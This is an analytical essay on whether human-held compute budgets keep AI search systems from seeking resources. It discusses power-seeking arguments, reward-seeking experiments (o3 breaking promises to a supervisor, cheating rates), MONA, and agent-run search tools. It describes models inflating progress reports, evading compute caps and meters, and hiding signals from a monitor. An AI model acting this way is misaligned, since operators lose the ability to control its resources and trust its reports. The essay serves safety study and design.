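The argument still applies to choices inside the run. If one line of work leads to two of the three remaining results and another leads to one, two thirds of the possible rankings of those results favour the first line. Likewise, if the model can either stop now with one result or carry on towards the other two, two thirds favour carrying on. A model with a fixed total budget therefore still tends to keep its options open when allocating effort, and to put off stopping when it can choose when to stop.

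Turner and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their theorem. It covers only optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can observe completely, and it counts every rearrangement of the rewards equally, although designers choose rewards with some care. A sequel, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drops the requirement that policies be optimal and finds similar tendencies in many kinds of decision-makers whose choices can be redirected towards different goals. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the leading theorems of this type face five challenges. The case for human-held budgets does not depend on this dispute, because there is less to worry about if the theorems fail, and even if they hold, an agent gains nothing by pursuing outcomes it cannot bring about.

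### Four conditions

"Cannot bring about" is a hard standard for a real system to meet. The argument depends on four conditions: no action by the model can affect the budget, nothing rewards the model for later runs, the evaluator is sound, and the memory passed between runs contains no independent plan. Considering what happens when each condition fails shows why the argument needs it.

Suppose the model has a $10,000 budget and can message the operator to ask for another $10,000. Writing the message uses $50 of compute, which lowers the model's chance of completing its task by about 0.1 percentage points, while getting the extra money raises that chance by about 15 points. The message is therefore worth sending if it has more than about a 0.7 percent chance of working. An operator who grants even one such request in a hundred gives the model a reason to ask, so the budget is not fixed in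 the sense the argument requires.

This is a problem for Karnofsky's tool, which is supposed to report when it needs more resources. Its requests are harmless if nothing rewards the model for having them granted. Otherwise, they create the same incentive as progress reports that determine whether a run is extended. An operator can still accept requests without creating this incentive by using them only to plan future runs, provided that nothing rewards the model for those runs either.

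A system can also use resources beyond its budget without anyone granting an extension. The cap may count model calls but not the evaluator's machine time, as in Google's settings for AlphaEvolve. The essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* says that an AI's definition of "resources" may also change as it learns more about the world. A model that has learned to stay within its allotted processors may not count a free online service as a processor. It is safer for the operator to block everything outside a short list of permitted actions than to rely on the model's understanding of the rule.

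The condition about later runs follows from Drexler's requirement that a task have an end. Suppose that when a run looks promising, the operator gives its successor $20,000 instead of $10,000. By the table, the increase is worth $30,000 to a planner that benefits from the successor's result and nothing to one that doesn't. Only the first planner has a reason to exaggerate its results. Whether training gives models a stake in later runs is central to the view that the incentive comes from training.

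The evaluator must also be sound, because a flaw that lets a model cheat can undo the other limits, even though it reduces the model's need for more compute. A program that takes control of the evaluator's machine may gain access to the record of the run's compute use. If the objective penalizes compute use, the model also gains by using compute that the meter misses. If a flaw lets the score rise without limit, the diminishing returns in the table disappear. A proof checker such as Lean avoids most of these problems by giving a yes-or-no result that doesn't depend on how persuasive the model is, but a person still has to check that the formal statement is the one they meant to prove.

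The condition on memory is the hardest to state exactly. Drexler recommends giving different problems to fixed copies of a system that remember nothing of earlier ones, so that each decision stands alone. That would severely hamper a long mathematical search, which builds on its earlier attempts. The memory therefore has to record results but not intentions. A list of failed lemmas meets this condition. An instruction for the next session to describe the approach as nearly finished, so that the operator will extend the deadline, is a plan to get resources. The next session may follow it even if it gains nothing, because models tend to follow instructions in the text they receive. A plan can therefore be spread across several runs without any single run containing all of it.

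Programs and their scores leave little room for such plans, though comments in the code could hold a few sentences. Free-form notes leave much more room, which an operator can reduce by storing only statements that the evaluator has checked. But this discards the hunches and half-finished arguments that might have helped the next attempt. AlphaEvolve comes closest to meeting all four conditions when its option for model-written instructions is switched off and its candidate programs have no network access.

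### More compute would still help

Even when all four conditions hold, the arrangement removes only the system's opportunity to gather resources. The resources are still just as useful to it, so if a software bug or a carelessly granted permission gives it a new way to access the budget, it again has the full incentive to seek them.

Economists call the value of slightly relaxing a limit its shadow price. In the example, one more dollar of compute is worth about $4.16 at a budget of $10,000, $1.04 at $30,000 and $0.26 at $50,000. If the system can get around the limit, the tightest budget therefore creates the strongest incentive to seek more compute, even though it looks the most cautious.

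Critics of tool AI would add that a capable search has to estimate the value of more compute. Karnofsky quotes an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Singularity Institute, that even an AI that only answers questions needs goals in order to decide how to think. Karnofsky found this vague, and replied that ordinary software optimizes all the time without wanting anything. The argument is more definite for mathematical search. To divide a budget well between two approaches, a model has to estimate what more compute would add to each, and the same estimates show what a larger total would add. A model that does this well already has the information that would make a bigger budget attractive, and lacks only a way to act on it.

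Defenders have a good reply to part of this, which is that the usefulness of more compute does not by itself create an incentive to seek it. A student would do better in an exam with an extra hour, but if the student can't change the clock and the invigilator never makes exceptions, the only sensible plan is to use the time well. Likewise, a model's estimates of what more compute would bring do no harm as long as they are used only to divide a fixed total. But the reply holds only if the model can't change its own budget. That depends on the installation, and the operator has to check it again whenever the model gains a new tool or gets better at finding bugs.

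Operators can also prepare for the possibility that the model finds a way to get more compute. If any failed attempt ends the run, then at a budget of $10,000, trying to gain another $10,000 is worthwhile only if the attempt has at least a 67 percent chance of working. At $50,000 the figure is 98 percent, because the model has more to lose and the extra money would help it less. A generous fixed budget with a firm penalty is therefore safer than a small one, as long as the operator notices failed attempts, since undetected ones carry no penalty.

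Drexler's charge for resources goes further by lowering the value of having more. If each dollar of compute counts as a dollar against the model's reward, and the budget is $30,000, another $10,000 would add $7,500 to the reward and subtract $10,000, so the model would turn down an extension. Doubling the charge would leave it no reason to seek more than $20,000. A fixed budget and a charge partly compensate for each other's failures, since the charge still discourages spending if the cap can be exceeded, and the cap still holds if the charge is too low. But the charge works only if the model has learned to treat compute as a cost, which writing a price into the settings file does not ensure. Drexler also concedes that reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more frequent when it earns a higher score, could drive harmful behaviour on a large scale, for example if a system with full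 internet access learned to maximize the flow of money into certain accounts.

The people running the project may still want more computing power. Drexler expects the organisations that use AI services to pursue resources eagerly, even if the services do not. In the example, an operator who values a solution at $200,000 and has budgeted $10,000 has good reason to spend another $20,000. A human-held budget leaves that decision to someone who must also pay for the computing and answer for the result.

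## The case that the incentive comes from training, whoever holds the budget

The case for fixed budgets assumes that a model values only the run it is working on. Operators cannot set this in a configuration file, because a model's values and working habits come from its training. Some writers therefore think that training matters more than who controls the machines.

An older version of the argument doesn't depend on training. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Stephen Omohundro argues that because all computation and physical action use space, time, matter and energy, a system that always picks the action that best serves its goal will tend to acquire more of them, by trade or by theft. Even a chess-playing robot, in his example, will resist being switched off and try to break into other machines to copy itself unless its designers take special precautions. Omohundro also considers locking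 a system's hardware so that it cannot improve itself, a restriction much like a compute budget. He argues that an intelligent system would treat the lock as another problem to solve in pursuit of its goal.

Drexler's answer was to make the task finite, so that extra resources would be wasted. Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that this may not be enough. An AI whose goal is to make at least a million paperclips wouldn't stop at a million, he says, because a sensible agent is never completely certain that it has succeeded. It may have miscounted, so making more would slightly raise its chance of success. If the goal is exactly a million, it can count them again and build computers to think about what it may have overlooked. Bostrom adds that even an AI that settles for a 95 percent chance of success might choose a drastic plan, if that is the first one it thinks of that meets the standard.

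### What a checked proof settles

Rereading a proof is the mathematical equivalent of recounting paperclips, and Lean does it very thoroughly. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis ran to 17 million lines. According to Understanding AI, it could be wrong only if several proof checkers all had unnoticed bugs.

That leaves a tiny doubt, and whether it matters to an AI depends on how much the AI pays for compute. If the chance of such bugs is one in a million and a correct proof is worth $200,000, removing the doubt completely is worth 20 cents. An AI that pays for its compute would stop checking, while one that pays nothing would continue, as Bostrom feared.

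Whether an AI gains anything from further checking also depends on its goal. An AI that wants the hypothesis to be truly proved can always doubt that Lean is sound, or that the formal statement means what people take it to mean. But if training rewarded the AI whenever Lean accepted a proof, and it came to value exactly that, it would gain nothing from checking further once Lean had accepted the proof, unless it doubted its own record of the result.

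So a checked proof largely removes Bostrom's reason for gathering resources after success. The reason for gathering them before a proof is found remains, and it applies throughout a failed run.

### Yudkowsky's reading of the Riemann proof

Eliezer Yudkowsky took the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a warning. In November 2026 he wrote that it was the one mathematical result people had named in advance as an early warning of dangerously advanced AI. He compared the announcement, in a passage Understanding AI also quotes, to a private company reporting that a million tons of uranium had been enriched to 15 percent. Weapons need about 90 percent, so the stockpile is not yet deadly, but the plant that produced it may be able to enrich uranium further. He expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at anything with a definite test, including building better AI.

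Yudkowsky's forecast is about ability. He did not write that Claude had tried to get more computing power, and his argument does not require that it had. The forecast may be wrong because, as Understanding AI notes, the skill used to solve this problem may not extend far beyond mathematics and code. Even if the forecast is right, a model could be excellent at acquiring machines when someone trains it to do so and have no inclination to acquire them otherwise.

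A proof harms nobody, but developers use the same kind of training, which rewards each result that passes a test, for many tasks besides proofs. If that training also teaches models to gather resources, they will bring the habit to mathematical runs, even though nobody intended it.

### When the next run counts

Suppose a run ends without a proof, and the operator reads the model's report to decide whether to pay for another run. The operator pays with probability 0.3 if the report is honest and 0.6 if it is inflated. In either case, the new run succeeds with probability 0.2. The probability of a later success is therefore 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 after an honest report and 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 after an inflated one.

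Inflating the report gains the model nothing if training rewards it only for the present run, but adds 0.06 to its expected successes if training also rewards it for the next run. The operator, the budget and the odds are the same in both cases. A person still decides whether to renew, but the model can influence that decision, and training determines whether it has a reason to do so.

The reason grows if one renewal can lead to another. Suppose each new run takes up a new problem on the same terms, and let *w* be the weight that training gives each run relative to the one before. At *w* = 0 only the present run counts, and at *w* = 1 all runs count equally. The expected gain from always inflating, in successes weighted this way, is:

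| Weight *w* | One renewal at most | No limit on renewals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.21 |

Auditing can cancel the gain from inflating a report. If training subtracts the value of one success each time an auditor catches an inflated report, then with a single renewal at full weight the auditor has to catch more than 6 percent of them. That seems achievable when a report claims a lemma nobody proved, but it is harder when a report calls a dead end "promising". Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that current models routinely downplay problems to score well.

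A developer might give later runs weight on purpose, by training a model on whole projects so that it learns to plan across them. Later runs can also gain weight by accident, if the developer collects reports from projects in which the renewed run succeeded and trains the next model to imitate them. Suppose half of all reports are inflated, and inflated reports are twice as likely to be collected. Two thirds of the collected reports will then be inflated. The share rises to 80 percent after a second round and 89 percent after a third. This happens even if no model is trying to affect later runs, because the developer selects examples by how those runs turned out.

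### Habits that spread alongside success

Biologists describe this kind of change with the Price equation. In its simplest form, the average level of a trait changes by the covariance between the trait and reproductive success, divided by average success. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) derive the same equation for reinforcement learning, where the "offspring" of an answer are the similar answers that training makes more likely. They use it to describe "hitchhiking", in which a trait that the reward does not target becomes more or less common as training shifts probability between answers. In their tests on language models, the equation's estimates closely tracked the measured changes.

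Hitchhiking could produce a resource-seeking tendency even under a fixed budget. Suppose a model works carefully in half of its attempts, and solves 40 percent of problems when it is careful and 20 percent when it is careless. It also asks for extra machines in 80 percent of careful attempts and 20 percent of careless ones, and the operator always refuses. Attempts with a request still succeed more often than those without one, at 36 percent compared with 24 percent, because more of them are careful. If training makes each kind of attempt more common in proportion to its success, the share with a request rises from 50 to 60 percent after one round. It eventually settles at 80 percent, when all attempts are careful.

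Soubki and colleagues show that the mechanism works, but the requests for machines are an invented example. A real tendency of this kind would depend on which habits happen to accompany good mathematics. It would be fairly easy to prevent by penalizing requests or by training on tasks where careful attempts make no requests.

Training can teach a model a habit that involves no thought about reward. Redwood Research gives the example of a neural network circuit that makes an AI more likely to grab trash when trash is near. If grabbing trash earns reward, training strengthens the circuit, even if the circuit doesn't represent reward. A reward-seeking motivation instead favours whatever action the model believes will lead to high reward.

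The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reinforcement learning does not in general produce models that aim at reward. If it always did, the argument goes, a learning process could force anyone to become a drug addict, since drugs would provide the reward. Some algorithms are guaranteed to find the best policy because they keep a table of every situation and pass the value of a distant reward back through it step by step. A person who has never taken a drug has no such table, and neither does a language model, so whether a particular model aims at reward has to be tested by experiment.

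The answer affects what an operator should look for. A model with a simple habit of asking for machines will ask even when they are useless, as with the single circle, so a few easy tasks would reveal the habit. A reward-seeker asks only when it expects the request to earn reward, and may behave perfectly on a test where it expects asking to be penalized.

### Measuring whether a model follows its grader

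A reward-seeker is hard to recognize because it acts just like a well-intentioned model whenever the grader, the process that scores its work, rewards what the developers want. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for hidden misbehaviour, and OpenAI found a way to tell the two apart by changing a model's beliefs about what the grader rewards and observing whether its behaviour changed. Their paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on those beliefs.

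They could have put the new belief into the prompt, but a capable model might disbelieve it or take it for a test. Instead they trained the model further on invented papers, news articles and textbooks that treated the belief as fact. One belief concerned Python style, where a programmer can write the same repeated operation as a loop or as a more compact "comprehension". One copy of the model learned that graders reward comprehensions while users prefer loops, and another copy learned the reverse. For a feature *f*, such as comprehensions, the measure is

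grader gap = (rate of *f* when the grader wants *f* and the rival does not) − (rate of *f* when the rival wants *f* and the grader does not).

The users' opposing preference matters because a model that learned only about the grader might use comprehensions for reasons other than pleasing it. The model might infer that users like them too, or use them just because it has read so much about them. When users want the opposite, the model can't satisfy both them and the grader. If the two copies use comprehensions in 70 and 30 percent of their programs, for example, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favour.

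The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run, before any safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader against both users and OpenAI's leadership more than earlier versions did. In conflicts that didn't involve the grader, the gap stayed small and changed comparatively little.

In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then found that it could not finish the task without it. An early version broke the promise 40 percent of the time after learning that the grader rewarded finished tasks, and 24 percent after learning that it rewarded honesty. A late version broke it 87 percent of the time in the first case and 9 percent in the second. The late version therefore looked more trustworthy than the early one when both believed that the grader rewarded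 honesty.

To check the method, the researchers trained three models: one to favour the user, one to favour the grader and one to favour OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure correctly identified whom each model favoured. The researchers also measured a model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests. Its average gap on comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training.

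This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model follow its grader, but the trend over training comes from a single run, and its strength varied from test to test. The effect may not hold for other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. One project on one model cannot overturn the result for o3, but it is evidence against assuming that reinforcement learning always produces the effect.

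Unlike the o3 versions, finished models have also had safety training. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports the results of a December 2026 benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. Across 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8 percent of the time and Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 4.1 percent of the time. Models from several other companies had rates of 10 percent or more. A reward-seeker could get a low score by recognizing the test, so these figures are less reassuring than they look. They are still informative, because OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that do better on such a test also tend to do better in real use.

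None of these experiments gave a model a compute budget to exceed, so they are only indirect evidence about long, capped tasks. Suppose a model like the late o3 version is two days into a three-day search and finds a way to keep working past the limit. Its choice may depend on whether it thinks the grader checks compute as well as the proof. If training enforced every cap and penalized attempts to evade it, the model would probably comply. If training scored only the final answer and some caps could be evaded, the model could have learned that evading a cap raises its score. Until the model finds a way to exceed its budget, the operator sees it stay within budget in both cases.

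Such learning is also likely to show in a mathematical run. Qi and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on flawed tasks that rewarded cheating. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, the model cheated on other graded tasks but still refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet, except when a prompt said that it would be graded and a grader was clearly visible. A proof search, in which Lean or another evaluator scores one attempt after another, resembles a graded task more than almost any other work does.

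### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Training models on a wider range of tasks may make reward-seeking more common. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that, with the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, and seeking reward is one of them.

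Suppose, for example, that each of 1,000 training rounds makes every strategy that works in that round's environment 1 percent more influential. At the start, a trick that works in only one environment is 10,000 times as influential as the general strategy of working out what the grader rewards. If every round uses that environment, both strategies grow by the same factor and the trick keeps its lead. If developers instead spread the rounds evenly over 20 environments, the trick gains influence in only 50 rounds and grows by a factor of 1.6. The general strategy gains influence in all 1,000 rounds and grows by a factor of about 21,000, which is enough to overtake the trick.

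An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, has a similar result. The less likely reward-seeking is at the start, the more variety is needed for it to dominate after training, but enough variety can still make it dominate. These models do not establish whether the general strategy will be aimed at reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that training could favour, and argues that it probably has no special advantage over the rest.

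If a model is trained on long, capped tasks that all enforce their limits, working within the limit succeeds on every task, and variety among the tasks should strengthen that strategy. If some of the limits can be exceeded and others can't, the strategy that succeeds across tasks is to test each limit. A model that had learned to do this would also test the budget in a mathematical run, however firmly the operator held it. A system trained only on proofs under firm limits has less opportunity to learn this than a general model that also writes software, browses the web and manages accounts.

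The prediction is about which strategies gain influence, and a strategy that seeks reward does not always seek resources. A reward-seeker gathers compute only when it expects the extra compute to raise its score. That expectation is often reasonable on hard mathematics, so the distinction is not very reassuring there. It is more reassuring on easy problems, or where the grader lowers the score for using more compute.

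### Training that stops at the end of a run

If training is the source of the incentive, developers can try to remove it there. The best-developed proposal, *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), limits how far ahead a model's reward reaches. It targets reward hacks that take several steps, where an early action looks harmless but sets up a high score later. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a model to choose each action to raise the total of present and future rewards, so the model can learn such plans even when no human would recognize them.

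MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Training rewards each action only for its immediate result and for how useful an overseer expects it to be later. The model can learn to take preparatory steps, but only those whose value the overseer can see in advance. The paper proves that a model trained this way has an incentive to control its present situation and reward, but no incentive to control later ones. In the example of repeated runs, this corresponds to *w* = 0 if each run is one step.

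The researchers compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests, so its measured score was high while its code was bad. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured score, but its code did better on separate, more thorough tests.

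In another experiment, a model summarized a loan application and then decided on it from the summary alone. The researchers had built the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the right answer, and a monitor penalized any mention of it. The model with ordinary training learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries. It described the finances of a Welsh applicant favourably and those of an otherwise identical English applicant with suspicion. With MONA, the model's decisions did not depend on nationality, and it did about as well as possible without that information.

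The third setting was a simple grid in which an agent was supposed to push one block into a hole, after which a camera would end the task. Agents that planned far enough ahead used one block to obstruct the camera and collected the reward twice. The agent trained with MONA pushed in one block, as intended.

The protection depends on where the bonus comes from. In the loan setting, the researchers also tried basing the bonus on the outcome when a fixed copy of the model made the decision from the summary. The smuggling returned because the model could now gain by influencing that copy. So if a developer rewards progress reports according to whether the operator renews the run, or whether the renewed run succeeds, the incentive to inflate them returns. A reviewer who grades each report on how promising the project sounds creates that incentive even more directly, since MONA cannot prevent a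 hack that takes only one step. Grading reports on accuracy avoids both problems.

Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step as large as developers can evaluate accurately. Lean can evaluate the result of an entire run, so for proofs a step could be a whole run, leaving the model free to find surprising arguments within it. MONA would then do nothing to stop the model from acquiring compute during the run, but a firm cap would. The two safeguards complement each other, although neither would remove a habit the model had already learned elsewhere. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA removes the incentive to plan multi-step hacks but doesn't guarantee that a model never will.

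Shorter steps would limit what a system could achieve in mathematics. The paper illustrates this limit with an example from Go, the 37th move in a 2016 game between the program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Experts first thought the move was a blunder, so an overseer would not have approved it, and training with MONA could hardly have produced it. The researchers do not recommend MONA for current systems because they think the risks are too limited to justify the lost performance.

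Rewarding a model only for its present run can lower the overall chance of a proof, even when the reward covers the whole run. Suppose a project is certain to get two runs. If the first goes straight for the proof, it succeeds with probability 0.10 and the second with probability 0.20, so the overall chance is 28 percent. If the first run instead spends most of its time on lemmas for the second, its own chance falls to 0.05, but the second's rises to 0.40 and the overall chance to 43 percent. Training that rewards only the present run favours the direct attempt. An overseer who sees the value of the lemmas can correct this with a bonus worth more than 0.05 of the reward for a success. If the lemmas are too strange for any overseer to judge, the project loses the extra 15 percentage points. A developer could recover them by rewarding both runs together, but this would also give the model a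 reason to inflate its reports whenever the next run is in doubt.

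## The case that competition moves search decisions into the model

The third view of human-held outer loops is that they will not last, however safe they are, because of competitive pressure. For example, a developer who gives up 15 percentage points in success rate to keep a model's rewards inside one run may lose to a competitor who doesn't.

### Why choosing what to compute pays

The writer Gwern Branwen made this case in 2016 in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, partly in reply to Karnofsky's proposal for tool AI. One of his arguments is that waiting for human decisions slows a system down. Suppose a proof search computes for six hours, then waits six more for someone to read the results and decide whether to continue. If the computing becomes ten times faster, the cycle shrinks from 12 hours to 6.6, and faster hardware can never make it more than twice as fast. Without the wait,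 the faster machine would need only 36 minutes. A developer therefore gains more from removing the person as machines improve.

But a rule that people write before the run removes the wait for human decisions just as well as a model does. The need for speed might therefore lead people to stop making decisions during a run, but it doesn't determine whether code or the model makes them instead.

Gwern's second argument favours leaving search decisions to the model, because deciding what to compute, and for how long, is a skill, and a system that learns it gets more from the same resources. For example, a medical trial whose results are checked as they arrive can often stop after a fraction of the patients that a fixed-size trial would need. Some neural networks likewise work longer on hard inputs than on easy ones, though they divide their effort and choose when to stop within a given total.

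The essay also gives a short proof that an agent can do at least as well as any tool. An agent can always decline to act and just report an answer, as a tool does, and it can do better wherever acting helps. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless. A real model can waste its budget on any new option it is given, so only experiments can show whether it gains from having more options.

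Another of the essay's examples suggests that a search making a few good choices by a simple rule might get most of the benefit of a clever planner. If everyone who arrives at a bank looks at two queues and joins the shorter one, the longest queue is much shorter than if people pick a queue at random. Looking at three or more queues shortens it only a little further.

A similar shift happened in chess. When people first played with the help of computers, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, people mostly picked among moves that programs suggested. By about 2007, according to Gwern, games were increasingly lost through human mistakes, and people now contribute mainly by preparing openings before the game. Similarly, an operator might be left with choosing the problem and the budget before the search starts.

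### The Bitter Lesson, applied to search

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made a related argument about the history of AI in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He observed that general methods that exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. The program that defeated the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to build in a human understanding of the game.

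Farahbakhsh and colleagues apply the lesson to mathematical and scientific search. They argue that a rule for deciding which past attempts a model sees is also a piece of human knowledge, because whoever writes it is betting that they understand the problem better than the model will. Under a fixed rule, a stronger model can only write better candidates, but if the model runs the search, a stronger one also searches better.

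The same history can support the opposite conclusion. Engineers wrote the 1997 program's search rules, and the program did not plan its own search. The general method that wins in the end may be to generate many attempts and keep the best, which would make elaborate planning wasteful whether a person or a model does it.

### How AgentDiscover hands over the search

AgentDiscover (Farahbakhsh et al., October 2026) is the clearest current attempt to act on Sutton's lesson. Each session begins with a briefing that gives the agent the best score so far, a target to beat, and limits on time and the number of candidates. The agent then queries a database that holds every earlier candidate, with the idea behind it and the candidates it came from, as well as a lesson from each past session. It can write its own tools and run experiments before submitting a candidate. With each submission, it names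 the idea and predicts the score. A server tests the candidate in a separate container that the agent can't access, then returns the score, the distance to the target and the number of candidates left.

The database makes the standard search rules easy to apply. The agent can carry out MAP-Elites, one of the methods behind AlphaEvolve, with a single query that returns the best candidate for each idea. It may use, combine or ignore these rules, and Farahbakhsh and colleagues have not analysed which strategies their agents follow.

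An optional second agent reads the transcripts after each round of sessions and writes advice for the next ones. Its instructions give the number of sessions and candidates the advice will cover and say that this "is not a budget for you to allocate".

The researchers tested the system on 24 problems. On eleven standard tasks, with at most 100 candidates each, it scored best on seven and tied for best on the other four. It also wrote programs for seven past contests on AtCoder, a Japanese competitive programming site, and each would have beaten every human entrant. Five of these contests cost between $120 and $200 each in model fees. A longer AlphaEvolve run had reached a bound of 0.961 on the inequality, and the system raised it to 0.96275 for $100, with web search switched on.

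Two of the rival systems also let a model direct part of the search. Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *EvoX*, have a model write a new rule for choosing and changing candidates whenever progress stalls. Qu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *CORAL*, let several agents work side by side on one problem and share their notes. OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve, and ShinkaEvolve leave the search to code. The most informative comparison is on the simulated processor, where every system used the same model and the same amount of money and a lower number of cycles is better:

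| System | What directs the search | Cycles after $25 | Cycles after $118 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve | Code | 1,248 | 1,174 |
| ShinkaEvolve | Code | 1,344 | 1,156 |
| EvoX | Rules that a model rewrites | 1,225 | 1,098 |
| CORAL | Agents | 1,257 | 1,148 |
| AgentDiscover | An agent | 1,016 | 960 |

AgentDiscover did better with $25 than any rival did with $118. CORAL also leaves the search to agents, but it trailed OpenEvolve at $25 and EvoX at $118, so handing over the search was not enough by itself. Farahbakhsh and colleagues attribute their lead over CORAL to cheaper handling of the agent's working memory. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small differences in the table may be luck, though AgentDiscover's lead is probably too large to be.

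### Tests of context resets and advice

From the fifth candidate on, AgentDiscover's server compares the cost of continuing a session with the cost of starting a new one. In a continued session, the model rereads its whole context, or working memory, at every step. If a new session would be cheaper, the server sends the agent a message advising it to stop unless it has a great idea, and saying that it will get another chance later. The agent decides whether to stop, but the main reason for its decision comes from the server's code.

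Resets also seem to help the search. After more than five candidates without improvement, a reset raised both the chance of a new best score and the size of the gain. In one run, on moving data between cloud providers, every improvement came right after a reset. The agent often chose when to reset, so this was not a controlled experiment. But if it reset when its prospects looked poor, the results would understate how much resets help.

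To test the second agent's advice more carefully, the researchers copied five runs at three points each, gave the copies one round of advice, and let each copy and its original continue for two more sessions. Within its first two candidates, the next agent beat the previous best in 73 percent of the runs with advice and 33 percent of those without. After both sessions, the run with advice was ahead in ten of the fifteen pairs, level in two and behind in three. If advice made no difference, ten or more wins in thirteen decided pairs would happen about 5 percent of the time, but the pairs are not fully independent. A stronger model wrote the advice for a weaker one, so the result may reflect better advice rather than any benefit of leaving the search to a model.

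In another test, four agents working in parallel found good solutions sooner than one, but at equal spending there was no clear difference.

### What moved and what stayed

*Organon* goes furthest in what it lets the agent rewrite. The table compares it with the other three systems.

| System | Allocation | Stopping | Total budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDiscover | The agent picks which attempts to build on | The agent can end a session, and code starts the next | A cap on candidates or dollars |
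| EvoX | A model writes the rules, and code decides when to replace them | Code stops at the last step | A fixed number of steps |
| Organon | The agent rewrites the rules and chooses the size of each batch | The agent can end the whole run early | 100 candidates |
| CORAL | The agents pick what to read, test and submit | Code, at the time limit on most tasks | A time limit on most tasks, but none on the two hardest |

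In all four, the official evaluator stayed outside the model's control, as did the total budget where there was one. On CORAL's two hardest tasks, runs continued until the results stopped improving. On one of them, the same kind of processor problem as in the table above, a single agent reached 1,350 cycles after 56 tests, while four agents reached 1,103 after 596. Some of that improvement comes from cooperation and some from running ten times as many tests.

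In EvoX, people also kept the standard by which code judges a search strategy. The code watches the search over a window of *W* candidates and gives the current strategy the grade

*J* = gain × log(1 + starting score) / √*W*.

A gain from a starting score of 2.6 counts about three times as much as the same gain from 0.5, because improvements are usually harder to make at high scores. If the gain falls below a threshold, code prompts the model for a new strategy, and strategies with good past grades are more likely to be used as the starting point. The model generates the strategies but does not set the criteria for grading them.

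Organon's agent revised its own search on all 21 test tasks, usually making the first revision after only a few candidates. One revision mistakenly made the search keep its five weakest candidates and discard the others. The agent noticed, corrected the rule and restored a discarded candidate that led to the eventual winner. A fixed search program would not have made this mistake, because it cannot change its own rules, but for the same reason it could not have corrected a mistake in them.

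This freedom exposes a weakness in budgets that count candidates. Across three tasks, Organon's agent had a different language model write 38 of its 300 candidates. On one task, it stopped using that model after ten candidates because they brought no gain and took more than twice as long to write. The cap of 100 candidates per task held, but it did not limit the tokens or time used for each candidate. AgentDiscover's agent can similarly run many experiments before submitting a candidate. A limit on model fees covers the tokens used for these experiments but, as with AlphaEvolve, not the machine time. An operator who lets the agent allocate the budget may therefore also lose control over part of the total, without changing any setting.

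Giving the model control of the search also means giving it tools. AlphaEvolve's model can only return edits to a program, but AgentDiscover's agent runs code in a container with a network connection, which it needs to reach the model's provider. By default the researchers remove its web tools and instruct it not to look up answers, but the connection stays open. The agents in AgentDiscover and CORAL also write free-form notes for their successors, and CORAL's agents can set reminders for themselves. The case for fixed budgets depended on actions being unable to affect the budget and on memory holding no independent plans. Competition can weaken both conditions even while people still set the total budget.

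### Poor strategies or good planners

Farahbakhsh and colleagues cite a comparison of fixed strategies in support of agents. In *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested 30 search programs on three mathematical problems with four language models, using more than 3.1 million model outputs. For each of the 12 pairings of model and problem, every program was allowed the same number of outputs. The baseline repeatedly asks the model to improve the best candidate so far.

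The most successful search program was hardly more complicated than the baseline. One time in five, it builds on a random earlier candidate instead of the best one. In simulated rematches with the baseline, it won most of the pairings 91 percent of the time. The probability of a result that good by luck is 0.023, but the test included 30 search programs, so luck alone would produce about 0.7 such results on average. The result is therefore no evidence of a real advantage. The full version of OpenEvolve won most of the pairings 3 percent of the time.

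None of the 30 let an agent run the search. The study shows that people cannot reliably pick a good strategy in advance, but it did not test whether a model would pick better. The remedy it tested is a fixed rule that starts 12 runs with different strategies, then stops all but five when they are a quarter finished, all but two at the halfway point, and all but one at three quarters. This takes 12 + 5 + 2 + 1 = 20 quarter-runs, the equivalent of five full runs. The average score was 85.75 percent, compared with 84.35 percent for five full runs of the baseline and 82.49 percent for five runs of a search program picked at random. An operator can write such a rule before launch and get some of the benefit that Gwern expected agents to provide.

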